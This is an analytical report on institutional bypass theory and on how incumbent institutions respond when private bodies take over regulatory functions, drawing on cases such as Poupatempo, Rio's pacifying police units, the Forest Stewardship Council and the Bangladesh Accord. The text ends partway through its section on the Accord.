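# How incumbent institutions respond when private bodies take over regulatory functions

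## What is an institutional bypass?

An institutional bypass is a separate, optional and lawful alternative to an established institution. It performs a function that the institution already performs and tries to correct some fault in how it does so, but leaves the institution in place. The name comes from heart surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a new vessel around a blocked artery. Mariana Mota Prado, a law professor at the University of Toronto, began publishing on the idea in 2011 and developed it fully with her colleague Michael Trebilcock in a 2018 book, *Institutional Bypasses*. The publisher's summary describes a bypass as a strategy for giving citizens a choice of provider, so that the old and new institutions compete. Prado and Trebilcock work in law and development, the study of legal and institutional reform in poorer countries, and most of their cases come from Brazil and India.

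Regulation is one function that can gain a second provider in this way. States inspect workplaces, certify products and set rules, and when an agency does this badly or not at all, a private body sometimes starts doing it. The established institution, which the theory calls the dominant institution and this report also calls the incumbent, then has to decide how to respond. Whether a private regulator fits the definition of a bypass is disputed. The theory grew out of a simpler case, the wait for an identity card in São Paulo.

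### Poupatempo

In the mid-1990s, a resident of São Paulo state could wait up to 60 days for an identity card. Clerks typed the application on paper and shipped it with the applicant's fingerprints to a central office for authorisation. Offices for different documents were spread across the city, and people often made three or four trips to the same counter because nobody had told them which papers to bring. In *How Innovative Was the Poupatempo Experience in Brazil?*, Mota Prado and da Matta Chasin (2011) used official documents and interviews with the reformers to reconstruct what happened next.

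Mario Covas won the governorship of São Paulo, Brazil, in 1994 on a promise of better public services. He wanted to privatise and to restructure the bureaucracy, and both reforms needed the state legislature's approval. Covas thought it too risky to propose both at once, so he submitted only the privatisation plan, and his advisers looked for an improvement that needed no vote. They settled on a one-stop office, which the governor could create by decree. Bahia, another Brazilian state, had opened something similar in 1995. São Paulo's version, Poupatempo ("timesaver"), opened its first unit in 1997. It let citizens get identity cards, driver's licences and criminal record certificates, and pay or dispute utility bills.

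The main innovation for identity cards was a scanner, which let staff send the file to the central office electronically. The wait fell to five days. The old offices kept using paper.

*Bypasses institucionais no Brasil* (Prado, 2021) reports that the programme grew from that single unit to 18 units in 2007, when it served an average of 50,000 people a day, and to 32 in 2012. For 2011, Mota Prado and da Matta Chasin give a daily average of 115,000, though that includes people who only telephoned. In surveys between 2001 and 2009, about 97% of users supported the project and 95% said it provided good services. These survey figures come from Poupatempo itself and cover only people who had used it, so they are weak evidence of how it compared with the old offices. The drop from 60 days to five is better evidence, as is a 2008 poll in which 74% of visitors had not considered going to the old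 bureaucracy, up from 67% two years earlier.

Poupatempo's results on cost are less favourable. One study, which Mota Prado and da Matta Chasin cite with a warning about its thin data, put the state's cost per document at 16 reais in Poupatempo and 12 in the traditional offices, while the citizen's own cost fell from 34 reais to 17. The programme later spread to smaller towns, where a unit has similar fixed costs but fewer customers. Prado reports that between 2002 and 2012 the budget rose by 709% and the number of users by 85%, raising the cost per user from 2.77 to 12.10 reais.

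Reforming an institution from the inside requires bargaining with the people who run it, some of whom profit from the way things are. A bypass needs much less of their cooperation. Prado adds that people who fear a reform because they cannot foresee its results can watch a bypass at work before they take a side. The bypass is also tested under real conditions, with the same citizens who use the old institution. A successful pilot project usually replaces the original institution as it expands, but a bypass can grow to full size while leaving the original untouched, or close without much disruption.

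The separation is never complete, though. Poupatempo at first staffed itself with the more motivated civil servants from the old offices. By 1999 the heads of those offices were complaining that they were losing core staff during a hiring freeze, and Poupatempo largely stopped recruiting from them.

### The six conditions

Prado's 2011 definition had four features. The later definition in her book with Trebilcock has six, and Poupatempo has all of them.

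First, the dominant institution stays in place. Poupatempo, for example, opened without closing any existing offices. A government that abolishes an agency and founds a new one is replacing it, which is a different and usually harder kind of reform. This condition concerns the design of the bypass and does not guarantee that the incumbent survives. São Paulo later made identity cards available only at Poupatempo, which meant Poupatempo was no longer a bypass for that service.

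Second, the new institution offers an alternative route that users are free to take or not. India created Debt Recovery Tribunals in 1993 to help banks collect bad loans. University of Toronto Magazine's *A Cure for Red Tape* (2011) presented them as a bypass of the civil courts, on the understanding that litigants could go to either. Prado now rejects the example because the tribunals have exclusive jurisdiction over such debts, so banks have no choice.

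The emphasis on alternatives came from Trebilcock. In *Institutional Bypasses*, a post on the publisher's blog, Prado (2019) recalls Trebilcock's objection that the 2011 wording would cover any private sector operating next to a public one. Requiring a bypass to be an alternative excludes the many private services that only add to public ones. Prado and Trebilcock (2020), in *Reactions to David Trubek and Camila Alves*, illustrate the difference with schooling. Parents who choose a cheap private school over a failing public one are using a bypass, while parents who keep their child in the public school and pay for a tutor are supplementing it. Since the user decides whether two institutions do the same job, one arrangement can be a bypass for some people and a supplement for others.

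Third, the bypass has at least one distinctive feature that addresses a perceived fault in the dominant institution. Poupatempo had the scanner, the single location and a booklet listing the papers that each service required. A second office with the same paper files would have been just a replica. The fault only has to be perceived, because Prado and Trebilcock set no outside standard for when an institution is failing.

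The fourth condition is separate governance. Poupatempo's founders considered putting it in the office of the governor's chief of staff, but the legislature would then have had to approve its budget every year, and hiring an architect through public tender could take six months. They instead housed it in Prodesp, the state's data-processing company, which could hire one within a day. The drawback was that Poupatempo had no guarantee of funding from year to year. Prodesp still belonged to the same state government as the offices that Poupatempo bypassed, so the condition can be met by separate management under the same owner.

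Fifth, the bypass takes effect in the same jurisdiction as the dominant institution. Poupatempo served people in São Paulo who would otherwise have queued at the old offices there. This condition is harder to apply when a service crosses borders. For example, some Brazilian lawyers take master's degrees abroad because law schools at home teach little corporate law. The degree has its effects in Brazil, but the school is elsewhere. Prado and Trebilcock suggest calling such cases "transnational" bypasses.

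Sixth, a bypass is compatible with the legal system it operates in. A governor's decree gave Poupatempo its legal basis. Prado traces this condition to her research on police reform in Rio de Janeiro, where drug gangs often offered protection and services to residents of the slums they occupied. Without this condition, the gangs might have counted as a bypass of the police.

Legality here includes what the state tolerates. Many low-cost private schools in India break the law on paper, but Prado and Trebilcock (2020), in *Reactions to Amy Cohen*, accept them as bypasses because the authorities largely leave them alone. They were answering Cohen (2020), who had asked in *Thinking with the Institutional Bypass?* about community groups in the United States that handle family violence through mediation and reparation to keep cases away from a criminal justice system they regard as racist. Under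 the definition, whether such groups count as bypasses depends on the openness of the government they are avoiding. Prado and Trebilcock concede that their list of bypasses may be too short as a result, but argue that a test of good purposes would be even more contentious. That seems right as a defence of a workable definition, but the definition has an odd consequence where the incumbent is the state, because the state can turn a bypass into an illegal scheme by ceasing to tolerate it.

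### Kinds of bypass

Prado and Trebilcock first planned their book around a division between public and private bypasses. Prado writes that the distinction proved untenable on closer inspection, and Poupatempo shows why. After it stopped drawing staff from the old offices, it turned to contractors. From 2006 private companies ran some of the new units outright, and by 2009 about 45% of Poupatempo's workers were contract employees. Charter schools in the United States, another of Prado's examples, have private founders and public money. Prado and Trebilcock (2020) say in *Reaction to Mariana Valverde* that they give such institutional details less weight than whether citizens have a meaningful choice.

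The book instead classifies bypasses by how they come about. Bellantuono, a legal scholar who reviewed it in 2019, quotes its definitions of the two types. Intentional bypasses are "conscious, planned, and centralized" attempts to repair a perceived fault. Poupatempo is the model case. Spontaneous bypasses are "scattered and uncoordinated solutions" that arise independently and together amount to an alternative pathway. The book's examples include private security in Latin America and private schools in India, where individual owners opened schools for the poor that together formed a second school system no one had planned.

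Bellantuono objects that spontaneous bypasses are also intentional, and he prefers the terms coordinated and uncoordinated, or centralised and decentralised. He has a point about the word, since anyone who opens a school intends to open it, but a spontaneous bypass has no overall plan. Private bodies that take up regulation will mostly be spontaneous bypasses in this sense, and they have no governor to clear obstacles for them, as Covas did for Poupatempo by removing or transferring officials who resisted.

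Overlap is normal among international organisations, whereas inside a country people tend to assume that the state has a monopoly of functions such as policing, so a parallel institution is surprising. In *Introduction to Symposium on International Institutional Bypass* (2017), Prado and Hoffman call an international bypass horizontal when it operates at the same level as the dominant institution. Their examples are the New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, both led by China, which bypass the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. A vertical bypass operates at a higher or lower level than the dominant institution. Regional arrangements through which central banks lend each other currency can bypass the International Monetary Fund, and the West African Health Organization can bypass the national institutions that provide health services in its member states.

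### The pacifying police units

A bypass can meet the definition when it is founded and still become the kind of institution it was meant to avoid. In 2008 the state of Rio de Janeiro began placing Pacifying Police Units in favelas, poor neighbourhoods controlled by drug gangs. An elite battalion, sometimes with the army's help, first occupied the area. A permanent unit of specially trained officers then moved in to patrol on foot and win residents' trust, and officers could earn bonuses if crime and police abuse fell. By 2014 there were 30 units serving about 400,000 people. An early study of the programme, *Process and Pattern in Institutional Reforms* (Denyer Willis and Prado, 2014), treated it as an institutional bypass. The units were not formally a new police force, but Prado argues that they worked largely outside the existing force's hierarchy and internal organisation.

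*The Pacifying Police Units in Rio de Janeiro* (Machado, 2020) draws on a decade of research to describe how this went wrong. The permanent police presence reduced gunfights and deaths at first. But each unit's commander came to control daily life in the favela closely, deciding which parties residents could hold, how loud the music could be and when the bars closed. There was no set procedure for these decisions, and nobody reviewed them. Most officers took "proximity" to mean standing in the streets with rifles. In 2013 officers tortured and killed Amarildo Dias de Souza, a construction worker, in the favela of Rocinha. After that year, new tactical groups went back to searching houses without warrants and stopping young black men, and police killings rose. By 2017 the programme seemed to have collapsed in the state's fiscal crisis, and gangs had retaken many of the favelas.

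Machado's explanation concerns the fourth condition. The units became formally independent in 2011, when they stopped reporting to a regular police chief and began reporting directly to the commander of the Military Police. But they remained part of the same corps and kept its unwritten rules, which the reorganisation did not change. One of these rules permits violence against people the police regard as criminals, and prosecutors and judges uphold it in practice by dismissing the cases.

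In *Reaction to Marta Machado*, Prado and Trebilcock (2020) accept that the units may have failed. They call the case a clear example of path dependence, in which existing rules reinforce themselves and become harder to change over time, and they stress that their concept only describes a structure and sets no goals for it. Prado has separately proposed that a bypass succeeds if it opens a possibility of change, even briefly, where change would otherwise have been very difficult. She argues that the units may pass this test, since the authorities charged the officers in the Amarildo case and the public outcry suggested that people had come to expect more of the police. The test is lenient, because a programme can pass it and leave residents no better policed than before.

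Poupatempo also differs in the kind of service it provides. Jedidiah Kroncke, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, observed that hardly anyone objects in principle to cheaper and faster documents, whereas people disagree about what a good result would be in policing, education or labour law. Prado and Trebilcock largely agree, and say a bypass is most useful when the ends are settled and only the means are in question.

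### Exit, voice and what happens to the incumbent

The theory's account of how a bypass puts pressure on the dominant institution builds on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman argued that dissatisfied customers or citizens can leave for another provider, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaint or protest, which he called voice. Helper notes that Hirschman arrived at his theory by thinking about the decline of Nigeria's state railway. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* explains that the businesses most likely to complain about the trains had moved their cargo to trucks, so the railway lost its loudest critics, and its managers, who had government subsidies, did not much mind the lost revenue. Hirschman (1974) added that voice gives the producer rich and detailed information, while a customer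 who leaves silently provides very little.

Prado and Trebilcock argue that exit to a bypass can itself be a form of political voice that spurs the state to reform. Cohen quotes their term for this, "exit-as-voice". Poupatempo shows how it can work. Demand at the first unit soon exceeded its capacity, the governor's office tracked the numbers, and officials used them to argue for more money. Politicians noticed that voters liked the service and opened several units shortly before the 1998 elections. Unlike Nigerian merchants who switched to trucks and no longer appeared in the railway's records, Paulistas who left the police station for Poupatempo were still counted in the state's statistics, so officials could see which service people preferred.

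The argument depends on somebody in power watching the numbers and caring about them. It is weaker where mainly better-off people leave, a worry Prado and Trebilcock share with Hirschman. They would make funding follow the user, so that an unresponsive institution loses money, but they admit that this gives the institution more reason to fight reform. There is also a case for fewer exits, since Schoppa contends in *Taking Voice Seriously* that limited opportunities to leave help produce collective action.

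Under the theory, a bypass can have three main outcomes, depending partly on how the dominant institution reacts. The bypass may replace the dominant institution, the dominant institution may improve until the bypass is redundant, or the two may coexist as rivals or partners.

Poupatempo produced at least the beginnings of each. It replaced the police stations as the issuer of identity cards, and the consumer protection agency closed its old offices once its counters at Poupatempo were handling a large share of complaints. The state housing company had to standardise its services before it could join, and then adopted the new system throughout the company, but neither this nor any other improvement made Poupatempo unnecessary. The motor vehicle department let Poupatempo handle only licences and vehicle registration. The federal police, over whom the governor had no authority, refused to open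 a passport counter in any Poupatempo unit, arguing that the programme's speed would compromise their security standards.

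## When does a private regulator count as a bypass?

A private regulator is a non-state body that sets rules, inspects, certifies or imposes sanctions. To be an institutional bypass, it must meet the same conditions as Poupatempo. The difficult questions are usually whether anyone can choose it freely, whether it replaces the state regulator or adds to it, and whether there was a state regulator to bypass. One difference is that Poupatempo served the people who queued there, whereas the firms that deal with a regulator are often not the people its rules protect.

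### Choice

Choice is "central to the idea of a bypass", according to a line Bellantuono quotes from the book. India's debt recovery tribunals are under the Ministry of Finance rather than the judiciary, but they don't count as a bypass because their exclusive jurisdiction leaves litigants no choice. Prado excludes all other tribunals with exclusive jurisdiction for the same reason. A private regulator wouldn't count either if a law made its certificate compulsory and allowed nobody else to issue one.

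Firms that are formally free to refuse a private regulator may have little real choice. In *Transnational non-state regulatory regimes*, Tusikov describes how Apple requires its suppliers to follow labour and environmental standards and prove it through outside audits. A supplier may refuse, but it risks losing the contract and has few other customers of that size. Tusikov also reports that British and American officials threatened internet firms with legislation or legal action unless they joined "voluntary" agreements against counterfeit goods and pirated films. She calls the result a form of enforced regulation. Prado and Trebilcock expect users to have "some meaningful range of choice among providers", and by that standard neither the supplier nor the internet firm has much choice.

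Some writers use the word bypass more loosely. Davis (2020), in *Two Types of Experimentation*, applies it to the United States Department of Justice, which prosecuted officials of FIFA, football's world governing body, for corruption. Such cases had previously been left to dysfunctional local institutions. One former official from Paraguay went to prison for nine years. Davis counts this as a bypass because the American prosecutors worked alongside the local ones. But an accused official could not choose to be prosecuted at home instead, so the case does not meet the six conditions. A private body that could punish people who had never agreed to its rules would not meet them either.

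### Alternative or complement

The comparison between a cheap private school and an afternoon tutor came out of an exchange about Brazilian law schools. Trubek and Alves (2020), in *Legal Education Failures, Spontaneous Bypasses, and the Reproduction of Hierarchy in Brazil*, list five ways students learn the corporate law that most schools do not teach: internships, professional master's courses, a private law school with a business curriculum, degrees abroad, and training inside law firms. They liken all five to spontaneous bypasses. Prado and Trebilcock readily accept only the private law school, because students attend it instead of a traditional one, while the other four supplement an ordinary degree. Prado and Trebilcock also allow that the same course could be a bypass for a student set on a big corporate firm, who may regard it as the core of a legal education, but not for a classmate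 heading for the civil service.

Most private inspection complements state inspection. Suppose a dairy hires a private auditor to check its hygiene, and the state inspector still comes every spring. The private audit is a complement because the dairy undergoes both inspections. If the state accepted either report, the audit would become an alternative. Even if the state didn't, a supermarket might treat the audit as an alternative by relying on it to choose suppliers and ignoring the state's findings.

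Prado and Hoffman appear to relax this test in *The Concept of an International Institutional Bypass*. They write that some bypasses are complementary or supplementary, but they also require a choice between the bypass and the dominant institution. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the whole system and the second is about each use of it. For example, the review in Jotwell describes Brazil's urgent care centres, one of the book's case studies, as complementing a hospital system that had resisted reform. A patient with a broken wrist still goes to either the centre or the hospital, and each patient who picks the centre shortens the hospital's queue.

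### Legality

Most private regulators meet the legality condition more easily than India's tolerated private schools, since no law forbids them. A company that writes labour standards into its supply contracts is using ordinary contract law, and Tusikov points out that it depends indirectly on state courts for enforcement. Those courts can also strike down a contract that breaks other laws, such as competition law. An association that used its certificate to shut rivals out of a market could therefore fail the legality condition.

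The law is stricter about functions that the state must perform equally for everyone. Prado and Trebilcock, in *Reactions to Kevin Davis*, say that giving two parts of a population different forms of policing would probably be illegal, and that an anti-corruption court in Indonesia faced a constitutional objection of this kind. The condition often has less force across borders because, as Prado and Hoffman note, many international regimes have no overarching body of norms for a bypass to violate.

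### Services and rules

A private regulator could pass all these tests and still face a limit that Prado and Trebilcock place on their own theory. Davis had compared bypasses with "experimentalist governance", a term associated with Charles Sabel for reform by small steps that participants compare and revise as they go. Prado and Trebilcock replied that experimentalist governance includes making rules, as in the European Union's regulation of energy, financial services, and food and drug safety. The bypasses in their book only deliver services within a single jurisdiction. A domestic bypass for rule-making would have to let citizens choose which rules to follow, and they expect that to cause "a number of dysfunctionalities".

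Prado and Trebilcock judge a bypass by what its users prefer, not by what experts consider effective. They concede that individual choices can harm the people who make them or others, and they leave the conditions under which this happens to future research. For an identity card, the harm to others is small, so the number of people who choose the faster office is a sensible measure of success. But suppose a tannery may follow either the state's limit on chromium in waste water or a looser limit set by a trade association. The tannery has every reason to choose the looser limit because it is cheaper to meet, and the people who drink from the river have no say. A pollution standard's popularity among polluters is therefore no evidence that it works, and may be evidence that it does not.

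This limit is not absolute, because people already choose some of their rules. Bellantuono mentions traders who opt out of state contract law and the state courts, which he treats as a type of bypass. Opting out is easiest to defend where everyone affected has agreed to the private rules. Even then, he warns, traders may opt out to monopolise a market, and the benefits are less clear when some users have no real alternative.

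The limit also concerns only rule-making, not all of regulation. If a state kept its own chromium standard but let the tannery choose between a state laboratory and a private one to test the water, the tannery would be choosing a service, which would fit the theory much better. People downstream would still have to worry that the tannery might look for a lenient laboratory, but they would at least know which standard applied.

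### Private regulators across borders

Prado and Trebilcock think rule-making bypasses are conceivable in transnational law, citing *The promises and perils of international institutional bypasses* (Prado and Hoffman, 2019). International institutions already overlap, and an optional second set of rules is less of an anomaly where no single legislature has final authority.

Overlapping rules alone do not make one institution a bypass of another. In their earlier essay, Prado and Hoffman compare the World Trade Organization with the 1992 United Nations biodiversity convention. Both have rules on who owns plant genetic material, and the rules seem to contradict each other. Neither is a bypass of the other, because they are not two ways of getting the same thing done. But some regional trade agreements could be bypasses of the World Trade Organization.

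These examples all involve governments. Victor Ramraj, a law professor at the University of Victoria, applied the idea to private bodies in a 2019 article, *International Institutional Bypasses and Transnational Non-State Regulation*. Tusikov understands such regulation broadly as non-state actors making, implementing or enforcing rules across national borders. Her examples include Apple's supplier programme and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that works with internet firms to remove child abuse images. In earlier work on whether courts could review private regulators' decisions, Ramraj (2016) described legal principles based on the nature of a body's power rather than its formal status.

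The concept of a bypass extends naturally to private regulators, since Prado and Trebilcock define a bypass by its function and care little who owns it. But a private regulator still needs a dominant institution to bypass. Tusikov writes that non-state actors often step in because they perceive states as unable or unwilling to govern an issue. These situations differ under the theory because a state that regulates incompetently is still an incumbent that a private body can bypass, whereas a private body is filling a gap if no state regulates at all.

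Tusikov gives another motive that fits the theory even less well. Companies sometimes set up private rules to pre-empt government regulation or weaken existing rules. A pre-emptive scheme may be optional and lawful, but it aims to prevent the creation of a public regulator, whereas a bypass must address a perceived fault in an existing one.

### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that brings together business, social and environmental interests, is a useful test case because it looks so much like a regulator. Kingsbury (2016), in *Global Governance as Administration*, lists it among the new forms of global regulation because it has detailed criteria for sustainable forest use and for certifying products from such forests. Companies that want its label must meet the criteria and submit to independent audits. Bernstein and Hannah (2008), in *Non-State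 Global Standard Setting and the WTO*, place it in a group of certification systems that draw their authority from the firms and other interested groups they deal with rather than from states. Joining is voluntary, though a firm may join because it fears a consumer boycott. Bernstein and Hannah think the rules and enforcement a firm then faces have more in common with state regulation than with a voluntary code that firms can easily drop.

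The council began work in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a forest convention, so there was no international treaty to bypass. Bernstein and Hannah say that most systems of this type emerged where international agreements were "either weak or absent". A weak agreement might have supplied a dominant institution, but here there was no agreement, and Prado and Hoffman's concept explicitly assumes that an institution already performs the function. Relative to the failed convention, the council is therefore a gap-filler.

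Within each country the position is different, because states have forest laws and agencies to enforce them. The council meets most of the conditions there. It leaves the agency in place, has its own governance, takes effect in the same forests, and is generally lawful. Its independent audits are a distinctive feature aimed at weak regulation. But even with a certificate, a logging company must comply with national law and satisfy the forestry agency, so for the company the council is a complement, like the dairy's private auditor.

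The best argument for calling the council a bypass takes the buyer's point of view. A furniture maker in Europe that wants wood from a well-managed forest could trust the exporting country's regulators, or ignore them and look for the council's label. Since Prado and Trebilcock let the user decide whether two institutions do the same job, the council could be a bypass for this buyer. I don't put much weight on this argument, because reassuring foreign furniture makers is at most a side effect of what a forestry agency does.

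States can also be customers of private certifiers. Bartley recounts that in 1990, before the council existed, the US-based Rainforest Alliance certified the teak plantations of Perum Perhutani, Indonesia's state forestry company on Java. The certificate gave furniture manufacturers and their Western buyers a state-owned alternative to timber from clear-cut and burned forests. Bernstein and Hannah add that several European government agencies later obtained certification for forests they owned or managed.

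The classification could change. Prado and Hoffman say that an existing institution becomes a bypass when people start to use it as an optional alternative to the dominant one. If governments agreed on a forest convention with its own certificate, and timber companies could choose between that certificate and the council's, the council might become a bypass of the new system without changing its rules.

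### Cohen's objections

The forest example relies on distinctions, including the one between means and ends, that Amy Cohen considers less stable than Prado and Trebilcock's definition suggests. A bypass is supposed to serve the same end by better means, and Cohen argues that this can hide a dispute about the end itself. Her example is the Lok Adalats, public settlement forums in India, which the book treats as bypasses of the lower courts provided that they offer a robust version of what courts are meant to offer. If a judge's job is to help individuals settle their quarrels, mediation is another way of doing it. But the American legal scholar Owen Fiss held that a judge's job is to interpret authoritative texts and declare public norms, which mediation does not do, so calling mediation a bypass means rejecting his view. Cohen adds that mediation did more than make American courts efficient.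 As the two merged, a new generation of judges became suspicious of adjudication itself.

Prado and Trebilcock reply that the two institutions' ends must substantially overlap, at least in the judgement of people who want to use the service. They also see a risk that interest groups will promote a bypass to disguise a disagreement about ends as one about means. They would probably call that an undesirable bypass, a category they have not developed. Their answer fits regulation less well than identity cards, because people often disagree about the purpose of regulation. For example, a forestry ministry and a certifier may inspect the same trees, the ministry to raise revenue from timber and the certifier to stop forests deteriorating.

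Cohen objects to the legality criterion because it lets the state decide which alternatives count, and she gives the example of community groups that handle family violence. She asks whether the definition could accommodate legal pluralism, the coexistence of state and non-state legal orders, and points to Ramraj's article for comparison. The book raises the question of whether a government restricts an alternative on principle or to protect favoured groups. Cohen suggests that the organisers could build on this question by citing decades of discrimination in American criminal justice.

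Prado and Trebilcock agree that illegal activity can bring about reform, citing the evasion of Prohibition in the United States and unlawful construction in China that led to changes in property rights. They still keep the state's definition. To show why purposes are hard to judge, they use the example of the Baptists and bootleggers who both opposed Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for religious reasons and the bootleggers for commercial ones. They also admit that the status of a group that hides from the state is hard to determine. Private certifiers seldom hide, since a label is useless unless people know about it. The question about protecting favoured groups matters more for them, because a ministry might ban a private inspector simply to keep its own fees.

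Cohen's last criticism concerns the line between public and private. Most people call it market competition when a new firm undercuts an old one, while Prado and Trebilcock call it a bypass when a government opens a better office. Cohen thinks these different terms hide how much the state shapes markets. Large retailers such as Walmart have tried to buy directly from Indian farmers and avoid the traditional markets, where traders keep order through kinship networks and informal credit. Some officials welcomed the retailers because their formal contracts and outside audits would make the food trade easier for the state to see and regulate. The agriculture director of the state of Karnataka spoke of creating "parallel" markets to get the traders to do things the government's way. Cohen wonders whether this is an intentional private bypass.

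Prado and Trebilcock class Walmart with Cohen's other hard cases, in which the distinctions are less simple than the book suggests, but give no specific answer about it. They say the concept remains useful where the distinctions are clear. Their view that choice matters more than ownership does not settle when a competitor becomes a bypass. One workable answer is to look at what the incumbent does. A retailer that only sells cheaper onions is competing with other sellers. It comes closer to being a bypass if its contracts and audits take over the job of keeping order in the market from the state or another established institution that was doing it badly.

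### Five kinds of private body

The table compares a bypass with four arrangements that resemble it. A delegate is a body to which the state has handed a task, such as the private security companies in Tusikov's example that guard and transport prisoners. The categories can overlap, as with charter schools, which are bypasses that the state pays for. A body's classification also depends on which incumbent it is compared with, so the Forest Stewardship Council belongs in two rows.

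| Kind of body | Does an incumbent already do the job? | What can the user do? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Yes, but users see a fault in how it does it | Use the new body instead | A low-cost private school in India |
| Gap-filler | No | Use the new body or go without | The Forest Stewardship Council, where no forest convention exists |
| Delegate of the state | Yes, and the state hands the task over | Often nothing, since the state picks the provider | A security company that guards prisoners |
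| Complement | Yes | Use both | An afternoon tutor, or a forest audit on top of national law |
| Market competitor | Yes, but the incumbent is another firm selling an ordinary product | Buy from either | A new shop with cheaper onions |

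## How can a bypassed institution respond, and when does refusing to cooperate work?

When another body takes on part of an established institution's work, some people in that institution usually resist. Whether they succeed depends mostly on whether the new body needs something only they can provide. The main case below is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a private inspection scheme that the courts ordered out of the country.

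### Why incumbents resist

Prado distinguishes self-interested from cognitive resistance. Self-interested resistance comes from people who expect a reform to cost them income or privileges, or to give them nothing in return for changing how they work. In São Paulo's police stations, some groups took bribes to speed up identity cards or forge them. Mota Prado and da Matta Chasin report that police chiefs involved in such schemes did not want the issuing of cards to move to Poupatempo. People outside the government also stood to lose income. Doctors who carried out medical examinations for driver's licences lobbied against having public doctors do them at Poupatempo. The *despachantes*, middlemen who charged a fee to get papers through quickly and often shared it with the clerk, lobbied against Poupatempo issuing licences at all.

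Cognitive resistance comes from people who do not know what a reform will do and would rather not risk it. Some officials in São Paulo had no selfish reason to oppose Poupatempo but still withheld their support, perhaps because it was an experiment. The reformers held a long series of meetings where these officials could raise concerns and make suggestions.

Prado admits that the two kinds may be hard to separate in practice. The federal police said they refused to open a passport counter for security reasons, which sounds like a worry about results. Mota Prado and da Matta Chasin wonder whether the police also wanted to keep their monopoly, avoid longer opening hours or protect income from corruption. Stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, because officials who want to protect income from bribes are unlikely to say so.

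Prado argues that a bypass weakens resistance from officials who oppose a reform, because it needs less of their cooperation, and from doubters, because it gives them some results to look at. Needing less cooperation matters because a few officials in one place can organise against a reform much more easily than the scattered citizens who would gain from it can organise in support. When Rio de Janeiro tried community policing inside its existing force, for example, other officers discriminated against colleagues who took part, and the scheme never spread beyond one small area.

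The argument is plausible but hard to test. Mota Prado and da Matta Chasin concede that they could hardly find evidence that an internal reform would have met fiercer resistance than Poupatempo did. They also warn that officials who lobbied against a bypass may turn to "a boycotting scheme" once it opens. So a parallel structure may make a new institution easier to start but no safer from resistance afterwards.

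### Seven responses

An incumbent can tolerate the newcomer, compete with it by improving, boycott it, obstruct it, co-opt it, imitate it or divide the cases with it. This list combines several literatures. Tolerance and competition come from bypass theory, where they correspond to two of its three outcomes, and Mota Prado and da Matta Chasin mention the boycott.

The idea of co-option comes from organisational studies. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that gave local farming interests a say in its programmes to head off their opposition. He used the term "co-optation" for absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat. Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) lists five responses to outside pressure: acquiescence, compromise,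 avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Boycott and obstruction would both be defiance in her scheme, and co-option is a form of manipulation. In research on transnational regulation, *Transnational Business Governance Interactions*, by Burkard Eberlein and colleagues (2014), describes competition, coordination, co-optation and chaos among regulators. Dividing the cases is one way to coordinate.

Some companies respond to new rivals by imitating them. Kim and Schifeling (2022), in *Good Corp, Bad Corp, and the Rise of B Corps*, studied firms that B Lab, a non-profit, certifies for benefiting workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. To be certified, a firm must pass an assessment and write these wider duties into its charter. Only about 7.5% of early applicants passed the assessment. The incumbents, large corporations run for their shareholders, kept to that aim but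 adopted some of the language and practices of social responsibility. The share of the world's 250 largest companies publishing social responsibility reports rose from 35% in 1999 to 92% in 2015.

Kim and Schifeling write that earlier movements of this kind tended to fail in one of two ways. Some, such as fair trade, welcomed big companies to grow and were liable to be co-opted. Others, such as the early microbreweries, kept big companies out and risked staying marginal. The B Corp movement had avoided both when they wrote. They found that harmful corporate behaviour and corporate reforms both helped it grow early on, because it could oppose the behaviour and try to outdo the reforms. This suggests that an incumbent's response can hold off one challenger and encourage the next, though the finding applies to regulation only by analogy, since these incumbents are companies rather than state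 agencies.

The table sets out what each response requires and what it is likely to cost.

| Response | What the incumbent must control | What it costs the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | A source of money that does not depend on its users | Users, and eventually perhaps its reason to exist |
| Compete by improving | Its own budget, staff and procedures | The effort and expense of a reform it had put off |
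| Boycott | Something the newcomer cannot get elsewhere, such as records, legal recognition or an official signature | Blame from users who wanted the new service |
| Obstruct | Permits, licences or police powers, or an ally who has them | Retaliation by the newcomer's supporters, and the risk of losing in court |
| Co-opt | Something the newcomer wants, such as money, legal status or seats | A share in its decisions, or responsibility for the newcomer's work |
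| Imitate | The money and skill to build its own version | An implicit admission that the newcomer had a point |
| Divide the cases | The power to decide who handles what | The harder cases, if the newcomer gets the easy ones |

Losing users can make it harder for an incumbent to compete. Bellantuono points out that people who switch to a bypass may raise costs for those who stay, either because the government moves investment to the bypass or because fewer users share the old institution's fixed costs. The incumbent may then have less money to improve with when it most needs to. Some of São Paulo's old offices did improve, and the central identification office eventually digitised its files. But that office belonged to the same state government as Poupatempo and did not have to rely on its users' fees.

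Whether opponents could successfully boycott Poupatempo depended largely on whether they controlled a service it needed and whether Governor Covas could remove them. The federal police succeeded because they alone issued passports and Covas could not remove their officers. The police chiefs who resisted were state employees, so he could remove them. Town mayors could keep municipal services out, so Poupatempo offered these only where the mayor was an ally of the governor. The doctors and middlemen had a lot to lose but controlled nothing that Poupatempo needed, and every unit eventually offered driver's licences.

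### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building outside Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The Bangladeshi state was responsible for inspecting such buildings. Within weeks, foreign clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord, a five-year agreement to inspect the brands' supplier factories and get dangerous ones repaired.

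Like the Forest Stewardship Council, the Accord complemented state inspection for the firms it inspected but was closer to a bypass for their buyers. The government and the factory owners had to decide how to respond to a private body doing a public inspector's work.

The Accord's engineers checked each factory for structural, fire and electrical hazards, published the results and set out the repairs in a plan with deadlines. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh campaigners and labour activists celebrate new accord*, the brands' main duties were to stop doing business with any factory that refused to operate safely and to pay suppliers enough to keep workplaces safe. Brands and unions governed the scheme together, and factory owners had no vote.

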